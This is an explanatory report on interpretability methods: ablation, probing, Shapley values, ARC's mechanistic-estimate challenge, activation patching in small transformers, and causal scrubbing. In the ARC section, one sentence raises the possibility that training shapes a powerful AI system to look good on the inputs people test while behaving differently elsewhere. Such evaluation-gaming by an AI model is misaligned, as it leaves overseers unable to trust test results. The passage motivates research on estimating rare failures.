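We can learn little about how neurons work together from the fact that every ablation does harm. In one made-up network, four neurons each carry out a separate step needed for the answer. In another, four neurons jointly store the direction of a pointer. Removing any one neuron could lower accuracy by the same amount in both networks.

The second network can be worked out exactly. It behaves like a dial with ten marks, 36° apart, and a pointer of length 1 that points at the correct mark. When the pointer is at angle θ, measured from the right, four neurons have activations 1 + cos θ, 1 + sin θ, 1 − cos θ and 1 − sin θ. These are 1 plus the distance of the pointer's tip to the right of, above, to the left of and below the centre. The readout scores each mark at twice the cosine of the angle between it and the pointer, so the correct mark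 always scores highest.

Zero ablation of the "right" or "left" neuron lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, and zero ablation of the "up" or "down" neuron lowers it to 40%. Every neuron looks important, and none has a separate function. The small difference between 50% and 40% is due to where the ten marks happen to lie. Mean ablation of the "right" or "left" neuron lowers accuracy to 60%, but mean ablation of the "up" or "down" neuron leaves it at 100%, even though the four neurons have equivalent roles.

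Probing single neurons doesn't help much either. If we number the marks from 0 to 9, the absolute correlation between any one neuron's activation and the mark's number is at most about 0.76. Yet the "right" and "up" neurons together determine the mark exactly. Ablation identifies four essential neurons, but probing them one at a time doesn't clearly show what each represents.

Each of the four neurons holds one coordinate of the pointer, but the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, since a network with its four neurons turned by 45° would store the same pointer equally well. It is therefore more useful to describe the group's pointer and how it turns than to describe each neuron separately. The trained network is messier because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The boundary at which a neuron goes silent depends on that neuron's own weights, so we can't describe the change using the shared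 pattern alone. Keane reports that such changes are fairly infrequent when the two largest numbers vary in size and position. If so, an account of the eleven might need a description of the shared pattern plus a list of the points at which individual neurons switch on or off.

Dense connections make equal damage even more likely. Zeroing neuron 2 throughout a sequence disturbs the few readable neurons that depend on it, but in a dense group, a disturbance reaches nearly every neuron within one or two updates. To tell the neurons' roles apart, an experimenter would have to look at which sequences the network gets wrong and which positions it chooses instead. For example, a neuron that marks a gap of four steps should matter most for sequences with that gap.

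### ARC's test of an explanation

A commenter asked Keane whether he could turn his argument into a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, which is one deduced from the network's structure rather than measured by running it on sample inputs. For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing such an estimate of its performance. Some estimates are very crude. For example, "The network chooses among ten positions, so its accuracy is 10%" is a mechanistic estimate, but it is wrong by 85 percentage points. ARC therefore uses two ways to judge how good an estimate is.

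One way to judge a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Running the 432-parameter network on one sequence takes 2,880 multiplications. A thousand random sequences take about 2.9 million and typically give the network's accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimate must be as accurate with the same number of multiplications.

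A single estimate could be close by luck. ARC therefore suggests adding enough random noise to the network's weights to change its accuracy significantly, and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions. Training new networks from different random starting points is a better check but takes more computation. ARC has set the 432-parameter network as a public challenge on these terms, and says it would consider a method that matches sampling a major breakthrough.

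According to a later ARC post, which presents one researcher's own view, ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but a working rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. The rule also applies to parts of a network, so if two neurons' activations are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimate can't assume that they are correlated in general. The formula for neuron 8 breaks this rule, however well it fits, because the reader obtained it from observed activations. The table for neurons 1, 6 and 7 follows from the weights, so it could be a step in a mechanistic estimate once someone has dealt with the rounding errors.

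### Counting bits in the 10-parameter network

ARC also judges an estimate by surprise accounting, which measures whether the explanation is complete. A fact that had a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being true carries k bits of surprise, so finding that a weight is positive, when it could equally have been negative, adds one bit. The total is the surprise of every fact checked for the explanation, plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it.

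The smallest network that ARC works through has two neurons and reads two numbers, p then q. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network must pick the first position when p is smaller and the second when q is smaller. It has 10 parameters and makes about one mistake in 13,000.

ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. After reading p, one neuron holds ReLU(p) and the other holds ReLU(−p). After reading q, they hold ReLU(q − p) and ReLU(p − q). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is q − p, and the score for the second position is p − q, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

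The trained weights are less tidy. The difference between the two scores has the form c·p − d·q, where c and d are positive but take different values in six regions of possible inputs. In four of the regions, only one neuron is active at the end, and it is enough to know which of c and d is larger. Both neurons are active in the other two, which contain the line p = q where the right answer changes. Here c and d must be almost equal. ARC counts the surprise as follows:

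| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons, which changes nothing about the network's answers | 0 |
| Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the form of the score difference | 0 |
| Check which of c and d is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Check that c and d agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions (11 bits each) | 22 |
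| Surprise left over about the accuracy | about 0 |
| **Total** | **about 40** |

The last check also gives the error rate. A mismatch of 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048) turns each half of the boundary between the two answers about 1/4,096 of a radian away from the line p = q. Together, the two gaps cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. ARC's estimate closely matches the measured rate and took only a handful of calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

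It is harder to judge whether 40 bits is low enough. ARC says the total plausibly matches the optimisation in training, because training probably had to make c and d almost equal. This is reasonable, but ARC has not measured the optimisation directly. Storing the weights at 32 bits each would take 320 bits, which is an upper limit, and the explanation is at least well below that.

### What the 32-parameter network adds

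The next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC could still check its regions one by one, but would no longer count the result as an adequate explanation, because a long list of separate checks takes too many bits. ARC instead looked for approximate symmetries, where parts of the network behave almost like mirror images of one another. One argument can then cover several regions, which reduces both calculation and surprise.

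The analysis produced two estimates that use different symmetries and different amounts of computation, and both roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it has more or less fully understood the network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller network. The analysis also led to a hand-built version of the network that is right 99.99% of the time.

For the 432-parameter network, a full list of regions would be too long. At 32 bits per weight, the weights total 13,824 bits, so an explanation that used even one bit per region would exceed this limit after 13,824 regions. ARC expects a successful method to combine finding what neurons hold, as ARC did for the first five, with grouping the remaining cases by symmetry. It also expects an algorithm to do most of this work, because there would be too many cases to handle by hand.

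### Does this ask for more than understanding?

One objection is that people can understand how something works without being able to predict how well it performs. Someone who knows how long division works may have no idea how often a particular pupil gets it wrong. Similarly, a researcher might find out what all sixteen neurons do and still be unable to calculate that the network is right 95.3% of the time. That calculation may be tedious and add little insight.

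The standard can also be too weak, because an algorithm might produce an excellent estimate through millions of small calculations without identifying a role for any neuron. ARC accepts this. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'", and says it cares more about applications than about understanding for its own sake.

The main application is estimating the probability of rare failures. If a network fails once in a million inputs, a thousand samples will almost certainly show no failure, and an informal description of the network's usual procedure may not mention it. An estimate deduced from the weights could include it. The second ARC post adds that training may have shaped a powerful system to look good on the inputs that people test, in which case good behaviour on those inputs would be poor evidence of how it behaves on others.

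*Returning to ARC* (2026), a post by ARC's executive director, compares the standard to normal practice in mathematics and physics. Researchers there may be surprised by the result of a billiard-ball simulation, but they expect an eventual explanation to predict that result. On this view, if the predicted and observed results keep differing, the explanation is missing something.

This is a good argument for using estimates to find gaps. The five readable neurons and the shared spiral don't explain why the 432-parameter network gets 4.7% of sequences wrong, even though they make it seem fairly well understood. But the size of a gap doesn't show where it comes from, and closing it doesn't guarantee a readable account of the neurons. To learn what neuron 9 does, a researcher would still need more specific tests, such as predicting which answers change when it is removed.

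### Later work on mechanistic estimates

The newest posts on ARC's blog in autumn 2026 don't announce a solution to the challenge. In the comments under the original article, Keane said he was getting close to an estimate, but nobody there reported testing an estimate against sampling.

ARC has meanwhile concentrated on untrained networks. In announcing a contest for estimation methods, ARC says that good estimates for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". It hopes to solve the problem for random weights first, then work out how to adapt the methods as training changes the weights.

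*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) made progress on this first stage. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network that passes its input through a series of layers without a recurrent state. The paper's method describes the distribution of activations in each layer with summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to the output, without running the network on any sample inputs.

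For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the estimate beat sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew for rarer events. But random weights contain no learned procedure, so the result shows that an estimate can beat sampling even when there are no neuron roles to find.

The method would be hard to transfer directly to the much smaller 432-parameter recurrent network. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power of the cumulant order. For four layers of 256 neurons, this ratio is about 0.016. The recurrent network applies 16 neurons ten times, which gives a ratio of about 0.6, so raising the order would reduce the error much more slowly. The comparison is rough because the conjecture concerns random networks with separate weights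 in every layer, while the recurrent network has trained weights and reuses them at each step.

Depth was also a problem in the contest. Its first phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to an informal account from August 2026 by jamesrahenry, an entrant who came 133rd out of 311 on the public results, methods based on clever sampling did better than purely analytic ones. One team replaced every approximation in the standard analytic method with the exact value and calculated that this version would still have come only about fifth.

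Trained networks add the problem of finding the structure that training has put into the weights and using it to improve an estimate. In a post on its research programme, ARC says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. ARC's executive director estimates about a 10% chance that it will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

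## A game-playing network with its neurons removed singly and in groups

Almost every ablation harms the 432-parameter network, which makes its neurons hard to tell apart. In other networks, a useful neuron can be removed without harming performance because another neuron can do the same job. To find such cases, researchers have to remove neurons in groups as well as singly. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), Fakhar and Hilgetag did both to a network that plays an arcade game. The two neuroscientists wanted to know how far brain researchers can trust conclusions drawn from damage to one area at a time.

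### The network and its game

In Space Invaders, the player moves along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and avoids their fire. A separate network compresses each frame into six numbers. The game-playing network receives the numbers for two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a shot is moving. Its 12 input neurons have negative labels, such as −1 and −4. It also has six output neurons, one for each possible action, and one neuron between the inputs and outputs. The 19 neurons are joined by 51 connections.

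An evolutionary algorithm produced the network by repeatedly altering 128 candidates and breeding from the best players. It changed which connections existed as well as their weights. It also set how each neuron combines its inputs, so the neurons don't all follow the formula given earlier in this report.

The network learned to play better than chance but much worse than a human. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a human player. Its score fell to 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it noise instead of the game, and to 129 when they shuffled its weights.

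### Removing one part at a time

Fakhar and Hilgetag removed a connection by making it pass zero for the whole game. They removed a neuron by doing this to every connection into and out of it. They ran 512 trials of 16 games for each removal.

Removing either of two input neurons, −1 and −9, lowered the score considerably. Most other neurons made little difference, and the score rose without neuron 4 or neuron −5. On this evidence, −1 and −9 contribute most to the score, 4 and −5 reduce it, and neuron 0 has little effect.

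Neuron 0 has a connection to itself, and cutting this loop did more harm than cutting any other single connection in the network. But cutting all 11 of neuron 0's connections, including the loop, did no harm.

A second measurement agreed with the results of the single removals but added little support for them, because it came from the same removals and had the same weakness. Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated how strongly the neurons' activities were correlated with one another before and after each removal. The removals that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most.

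### Redundancy, synergy and shared credit

Suppose a network is 90% accurate with neurons A and B intact, still 90% accurate when either one is removed, and 50% accurate when both are removed. The two neurons are redundant, because each can compensate for the loss of the other.

The interaction score introduced earlier (the joint change minus the sum of the single changes) detects this:

−40 − (0 + 0) = −40.

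A negative score means that removing the pair does more harm than the two single removals combined. The opposite case is synergy, in which the network needs both neurons. If its accuracy is 90% with both and 50% otherwise, removing either neuron or the pair lowers accuracy by 40 points, so the score is −40 − (−40 − 40) = +40.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also used the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Start with every neuron removed, restore them one at a time in some order, and record how much performance changes at each step. A neuron's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

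value of neuron i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here S is the set of neurons restored before i, and v is the network's performance with only those neurons present. In the redundant pair, whichever neuron is restored first adds 40 points and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two possible orders, each neuron has a Shapley value of 20 points. The values always add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and one with all its neurons removed, which is 40 points here.

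Each neuron in the synergistic pair also gets 20 points, because whichever comes first adds nothing and the second adds 40. Shapley values correctly credit both neurons in each case, but we need the interaction score to distinguish two backups from two neurons that must work together.

Scores for pairs can miss redundancy among larger groups. If any one of three neurons is enough for 90% accuracy, removing one or two of them doesn't lower accuracy, so every pair scores 0. Fakhar and Hilgetag's version of the score avoids this by averaging over cases in which other parts are missing too. It gives each pair −20 in this example.

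The sign also depends on whether the researcher measures performance or damage. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports a score of −0.89 for two neurons in a simulated walking circuit that fails if either is missing. That would be synergy in the terms used here, but the score is negative because it measures damage.

The main obstacle to testing groups is their number, which doubles with each extra neuron. Sixteen neurons have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets, 19 have 524,288, and 51 connections have more than two quadrillion. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore sampled 1,000 random orders of removal, which required testing about 70,000 different combinations.

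### A connection that keeps another in check

The group removals changed the ranking of several parts:

| Part | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | Little change | Highest of any neuron |
| Loop from neuron 0 to itself | Most harmful connection to lose | Highest of any connection |
| Neuron −4 | No marked improvement | Negative |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | Little change | Strongly negative |

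To explain these results, Fakhar and Hilgetag looked at what the neurons did during play. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input neuron −4 pushes its activation up, and the loop pushes it back down. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes more active than the other outputs, and the player stops acting. If the connection from −4 is also missing, nothing drives neuron 0 too high and the network plays normally again. This is a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second injury restores what the first one disrupted. Neuroscientists first described such effects in cats.

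A simplified version, in which normal play counts as 1 and freezing as 0, shows where the values come from. The player freezes only when the connection from −4 is present and the loop is not. Restoring the loop therefore adds 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is not, so the loop's Shapley value, the average of the two, is +½. Restoring the connection subtracts 1 if the loop is missing and changes nothing otherwise, so its value is −½. The interaction score is the effect of restoring both minus the sum of their separate effects, or 0 − (−1 + 0) = +1. In the real network, these two connections had the strongest positive interaction of any pair.

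A positive score can therefore mean that two parts achieve something together, or that one is useful only because it counteracts the other. The connection from −4 does harm only when the loop is missing, which never happens in normal play. Removing it from the intact network brings no particular gain, even though the negative value suggests that it hinders the network.

The explanation also fits the results of removing connections better than the results of removing neurons. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute neuron 0's high value to its loop. But when they removed whole neurons, neuron 0 always lost its loop and its input from −4 together, so those tests never produced the state in which the player freezes. Neuron 0's high value must have another cause, perhaps that it helped networks that had lost other neurons.

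Single removals were therefore misleading about this network, although they correctly showed that the intact network can do without neuron 0. This doesn't mean that neuron 0 does nothing or that its connections don't matter. Shapley values instead measure a part's average effect across many damaged networks, and that average need not describe its role in the intact one.

### Does a neuron's selectivity predict its importance?

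An earlier debate about image classifiers tested directly, neuron by neuron, whether probes and ablations agree. The probe was class selectivity, which measures how much more a neuron responds to one class of image than to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, defined it as

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and r is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1.

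To test whether selective neurons mattered most, they then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured the increase in the network's loss. In networks that scan an image with the same weights at every position, they removed all the copies of a neuron together. The rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095 in a network that read handwritten digits. In one that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less harm. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers. The results were similar when they replaced selectivity with a measure of how much information each neuron carried about all the classes.

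*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed that removing a neuron can do much more harm to particular classes than to overall accuracy. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

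Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicted the overall harm from removing it, but found that it predicted the largest loss on any single class fairly well. The second finding is closer to agreement as this report defines it, because it compares what a neuron responds to with the errors that follow its removal. However, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that the class with the largest loss was not always the one the neuron was selective for.

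Redundancy was another complication. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five neurons whose removal most reduced accuracy on a class, that accuracy fell by about 28% on average, and with ten it fell by more than 40%. Removing the same number at random made almost no difference. Leavitt and Morcos also cite work by Amjad and colleagues, who found a benefit from selectivity when they removed neurons cumulatively but not singly.

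Leavitt and Morcos then asked whether networks need selective neurons at all. They trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, so the networks could adapt to having less of it. In one network, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Training for greater selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

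So networks can classify images well with little information concentrated in single neurons. But selective neurons can still matter in networks that have them, as the bed neuron clearly did for bedrooms. Timing may matter too, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning early in training.

A neuron's activity and its importance can also differ in language models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined neurons associated with particular languages in 17 models. Ranking these neurons by how strongly they responded to a language gave different results from ranking them by how much changing them would affect the model's predictions.

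### Compensation in larger models

Larger language models can partly compensate for a removed part, though how much they recover varies. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, from models choosing between two names such as Mary and John. They compared removals that would lower the right name's lead by 0.5 if the rest of the model did not respond. In a model with 410 million parameters, the other parts made up for the whole loss, but in one with 12 billion, about 0.38 of it remained. Much of the smaller model's recovery came from heads that normally lower the right name's score and lowered it less after the removal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found similar opposing parts in other models and argue that apparent repair is often this opposition weakening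 rather than a backup switching on. Gupta and colleagues studied only one task, so the trend with size may not hold for others.

### What group removals could add for dense neurons

The 432-parameter network is small enough to test exhaustively. Testing all 65,536 subsets of its neurons on 10,000 sequences each would take about 1.9 trillion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Leaving the five readable neurons in place and testing only subsets of the eleven densely connected ones would reduce the number of subsets to 2,048. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes similar exhaustive tests on groups of seven to nine neurons.

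Removing neurons in groups could show whether some of the eleven are backups for one another, or whether one mainly counteracts another. Single ablations can't answer either question, even if every one of them harms performance. For example, two neurons might share one function and each have another of its own. Removing either one would then harm performance without revealing the shared function.

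Fitting a new probe to the remaining neurons after removing one could help to interpret the results, because it shows whether the quantity is still decodable. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) fitted new probes to pretrained models after removing the combination of activations that the original probe had used. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. The ablation hadn't removed the quantity, so the size of any drop in performance couldn't show whether the model needed it.

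But removing larger groups may not reveal much if the network is fragile. If the 432-parameter network fell from 95.3% to 10% accuracy whenever any neuron was missing, all sixteen neurons would have the same Shapley value, about 5.3 percentage points, whatever their roles. The real network is probably less fragile than that, but many of its larger subsets could still perform near chance.

Calculating each neuron's credit separately for each type of input would be more informative. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends Shapley values from a single score to several measures or a network's whole output. For the 432-parameter network, a researcher could calculate separate values for each gap between the largest and second-largest numbers and look for neurons that detect particular gaps. Even a clear match wouldn't show how a neuron detects its gap or how later steps use its activation.

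When several neurons hold a quantity jointly, even dividing credit among them in detail may not show what they do. In the earlier example of a dial, the "right" and "left" neurons would have equal Shapley values by symmetry, and so would the "up" and "down" neurons. We couldn't tell from these values that the four neurons store a pointer.

Fakhar and Hilgetag likewise caution that a Shapley value doesn't show what an element computes. They discovered why their player froze by examining the activity and connections of just four neurons, which the Shapley values had helped them find. In a densely connected group, the values may be spread across nearly all the neurons, so they wouldn't identify a few to examine.

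## Transformers trained on brackets and digits, where probes and ablations disagree

Disagreements between probes and ablations are easiest to see on tasks such as matching brackets or converting numbers between bases, where researchers know in advance which quantities a sensible procedure would use. The networks in this section are transformers, which keep a separate list of activations, called the residual stream, for each position in a sequence and update it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads copy information between positions. A head copies more from a position when the "key" computed there is a better match for the "query" computed at the receiving position.

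### Nested brackets

In a correctly nested sequence such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to predict the next bracket in such sequences. The main task used 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep, and harder versions used up to 40 kinds and 18 levels. The largest network has about 138,000 parameters. When a closing bracket's partner was at least ten positions back, the networks predicted the right kind at least 98.2% of the time.

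Sharma and colleagues looked for three quantities. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, which goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example above. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting. The third is the identity of the last open bracket, which the network needs in order to close it correctly.

A linear probe on the last layer identified the last open bracket every time. The attention weights also showed where the network finds this information. At the positions that need it, the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the correct bracket, compared with about 1.3% per position if attention were spread evenly.

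The other two quantities were harder to decode. For depth, the probe had an R² of 0.44 in the main network and between 0.71 and 0.89 in the harder versions. For distance, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.35, but R² was −0.17, so the probe's predictions were worse than always guessing the mean. Sharma and colleagues count distance as decodable because the correlation is positive, which is a lenient standard.

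They then removed what the probes had found. Each probe picks out certain directions in the residual stream, meaning weighted combinations of activations, and the ablation subtracts whatever part of the activations lies along them. Removing the depth direction from the harder networks cost no accuracy. For distance, they compared the probe's directions with the same number of random ones, out of 64 in total:

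| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance directions (points) | Accuracy lost, random directions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

By contrast, blocking the network's attention to the last open bracket lowered accuracy in the harder versions by 96.7 percentage points. Blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points.

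A patching experiment located the same step. Sharma and colleagues changed an opening bracket to the wrong kind, so that the network predicted the wrong closing bracket, and then inserted activations from the original run at the position of the closing bracket. This never corrected the answer when done before the second layer's attention, and always did when done afterwards. They point out that the second result was inevitable because nothing later in the network reads from any other position. The first result shows that the needed information had not reached that position before the second layer's attention.

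### Does the network really ignore depth and distance?

These results suggest that the network represents depth and distance without using them. But in an experiment in the paper's appendix, Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys that determine where the second layer attends. Removing 8 directions lowered the share of attention on the right bracket by 0.78, and removing 32 lowered it by 0.89. They conclude that the directions help steer attention, even though removing them from the residual stream does little harm.

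The two findings may be compatible. The probes read the output of the last layer. If the ablations also acted there, they removed the directions after attention had already found the bracket, too late to affect the search. The experiment on queries and keys acts earlier, so it could detect a use of the directions that the ablations would miss.

However, Sharma and colleagues report no comparison with random directions for that experiment. Removing eight random directions from the residual stream lowered accuracy by 48.5 points, so some of the lost attention may be due to general damage.

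The result of an ablation also depends on how performance is measured. Depth helps to predict whether a bracket will close next, but it doesn't determine which kind. At the maximum depth, only a closing bracket can follow, and at depth zero, the sequence can only open a new bracket or end. A network could use depth for these predictions, yet ablating depth might not lower a score that covers only the matching of distant brackets.

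The comparison between removing a direction and blocking attention is also not quite fair. Sharma and colleagues also removed the direction for the last open bracket from the residual stream, and the damage was again far smaller than 96.7 points, although the network certainly needs that information. A small effect from this kind of ablation is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use the information removed. The experiments establish that the network needs its attention link to the last open bracket, but they leave open whether depth and distance help form that link.

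Even the location of the link varies. One network, trained from a different random start, did the retrieval in its first layer instead of its second. The same thing happened in a simple language task, where the network had to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. Blocking the second layer's attention to the subject reduced three of four networks to chance. The fourth also used its first layer, and failed only when Sharma and colleagues blocked both layers. A researcher who had studied only one of the other three might have blocked only the second layer of the fourth and concluded that it doesn't need attention to the subject.

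### Digits in other bases

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task whose textbook solution has several steps. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from zero on the right. It must give the digit in that position when N is written in base B:

y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For example, 422 in base 5 is 3142, because 422 = 3·125 + 1·25 + 4·5 + 2. To find the digit in position 2, we divide 422 by 5² = 25 to get 16.88, round down to 16, and take 16 mod 5, which is 1.

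Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. Each network has about 18 million parameters, making it much larger than the bracket networks. They correctly answered 99.83% of test questions, which paired numbers and bases that had not occurred together in training.

A network that followed the formula would have to compute Bᴰ, then the quotient N/Bᴰ, then its rounded value. Linear probes recovered all three at the position where the network reads D, with an R² of 1.00 for Bᴰ and 0.96 for the quotient both before and after rounding. Probes recovered the answer best late in the network, at the output positions (R² of 0.94). These results fit the idea that the network computes the formula's steps in order.

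As a control for these probe scores, Darade and Thorat first tried to predict the same quantities from N, B and D with a linear formula. R² was only 0.25 for Bᴰ and 0.50 for the quotients, so the quantities are much easier to read from the network's activations than from the raw inputs. But when they repeated the probes on the untrained networks, which had random weights, the intermediate quantities were already substantially decodable, in some cases almost as well as after training. For the quotients, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

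An untrained network can produce such scores because its random layers turn the inputs into hundreds of different nonlinear mixtures, which a linear probe can recombine. The test for Bᴰ was also fairly easy. The probe data contained only ten bases, and so only a few dozen combinations of B and D. Darade and Thorat split these data at random, so nearly every combination in the test set also appeared in the set used to fit the probe. A probe with 384 activations could learn a separate value for each combination, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes memorised words. An R² of 1.00 is therefore weak evidence that the network calculates powers.

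### What the output positions read

To find out which of these quantities the network uses, Darade and Thorat patched the route by which the output positions read from the position of D. They ran the network on one question but replaced everything carried by this route with what it would have carried for a second question, the donor. The rest of the network still processed the original question.

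Suppose the original question is which digit is at position 2 of 422 in base 5 (answer 1), and the donor question is the same but for 847 (answer 3). If the output positions received the quotient along this route, they would get 33.88 instead of 16.88, and the answer should change. In the experiments, the answer never changed when the donor differed only in N, or only in B. When the donor differed only in D, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. In our example, a donor question about position 1 of 422 would change the answer from 1 to 4. The route therefore supplies the requested digit position and nothing that depends on N or B, even though a probe can read both quotients where the route begins.

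Darade and Thorat also blocked the route in different layers. Blocking it in the last eight of the ten layers left accuracy at 91%, and blocking it in the second layer as well lowered accuracy to 35%. They took this as evidence against the step-by-step account, because the outputs depend on information they receive in early layers, before the quotients are easiest to decode. But the quotients are already quite decodable at that stage, so the patching result is more convincing.

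Their conclusion is limited to this route. A separate search found that about 20% of the network's attention links were enough for 93.4% accuracy, and that these links carried N, B and D to the output positions mostly separately. They haven't worked out how the output positions combine the three, so the network might still calculate N/Bᴰ there. In that case, the network would use the quantity the probes detected, but not where they detected it.

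The network holds the quotients at a position where nothing needs them, which Darade and Thorat suggest could be a by-product of a transformer applying the same weights at every position. Weights that help the output positions combine N, B and D may produce similar quantities elsewhere.

### Parts that matter although probes read little from them

Huang and Chang (2025) found the opposite mismatch in an image network, in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a 12-layer transformer to count the black shapes in images containing one to ten of them. The transformer divides each image into patches, each with its own activations, and computes its answer from one extra position that gathers information from the patches.

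Huang and Chang used two images, one with a square and a rectangle and the other with only the square. They took the square's activations from the first image and inserted them in the same place in the second. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. Since the square appears in both images, its activations must contain some information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes on shape patches in these layers predicted the total count poorly.

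In the last layers, probes on the same patches were more than 90% accurate, but patching them no longer changed the answer. At the extra position, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that position changed the answer only in layers near the end.

The low probe scores in the middle layers probably reflect weak information, not just a weak probe. Inserting the rectangle's activations from an image with three shapes into an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. Some doubt remains because the probes had only 750 training images for 768 activations. That was enough in the later layers, but a weaker signal may take more data to find.

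The lack of effect in the late layers is also ambiguous. By then, even background patches contained the count, so changing one shape's patch left many copies intact. This is one of the misleading cases in the earlier table of probe and ablation results. Huang and Chang's explanation is that attention has stopped passing the count to the position that gives the answer. Separating the two explanations would require changing all the patches at once.

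### Testing a whole account by swapping activations

All these experiments test one part of a network at a time, whereas an older method tests a complete account of how a network works. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 series of posts from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied this method to a three-layer transformer that reads up to 40 round brackets and judges whether they balance. The network is right on 99.99% of random sequences.

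According to the initial account, two attention heads check whether a sequence has as many opening brackets as closing ones (the count check). A third head checks whether, reading from the right, opening brackets never outnumber closing ones (the horizon check). A sequence is balanced only if it passes both checks.

Causal scrubbing tests an account by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the account is correct. If a head passes on only the result of the count check, its output on one sequence should be interchangeable with its output on any other sequence that has the same result. For example, (()) and )( both pass the count check, so the researchers can swap the count heads' outputs between them, even though the second sequence doesn't balance. For any part that is irrelevant under the account, they use activations from an unrelated sequence. They make all of these swaps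 together, repeat the process with many random choices, and measure how much the network's loss increases.

Causal scrubbing is a form of resample ablation in which the account determines which replacements are allowed. An ordinary ablation tests whether removing the information that matters under the account harms performance. Causal scrubbing keeps that information and changes everything else, which should not harm performance if the account is complete. A drop in performance can therefore reveal that the account has left something out.

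Redwood Research scored each account on a scale where 100% meant the network's original loss and 0% meant its loss when its outputs were shuffled among the inputs. The initial account scored 88%. The researchers examined the two count heads and found that they also respond to a closing bracket at the start of a sequence, as in )((), which passes the count check but can't balance. Adding this condition raised the score to 93%. An account that also described how the heads get their information from earlier layers scored 72%.

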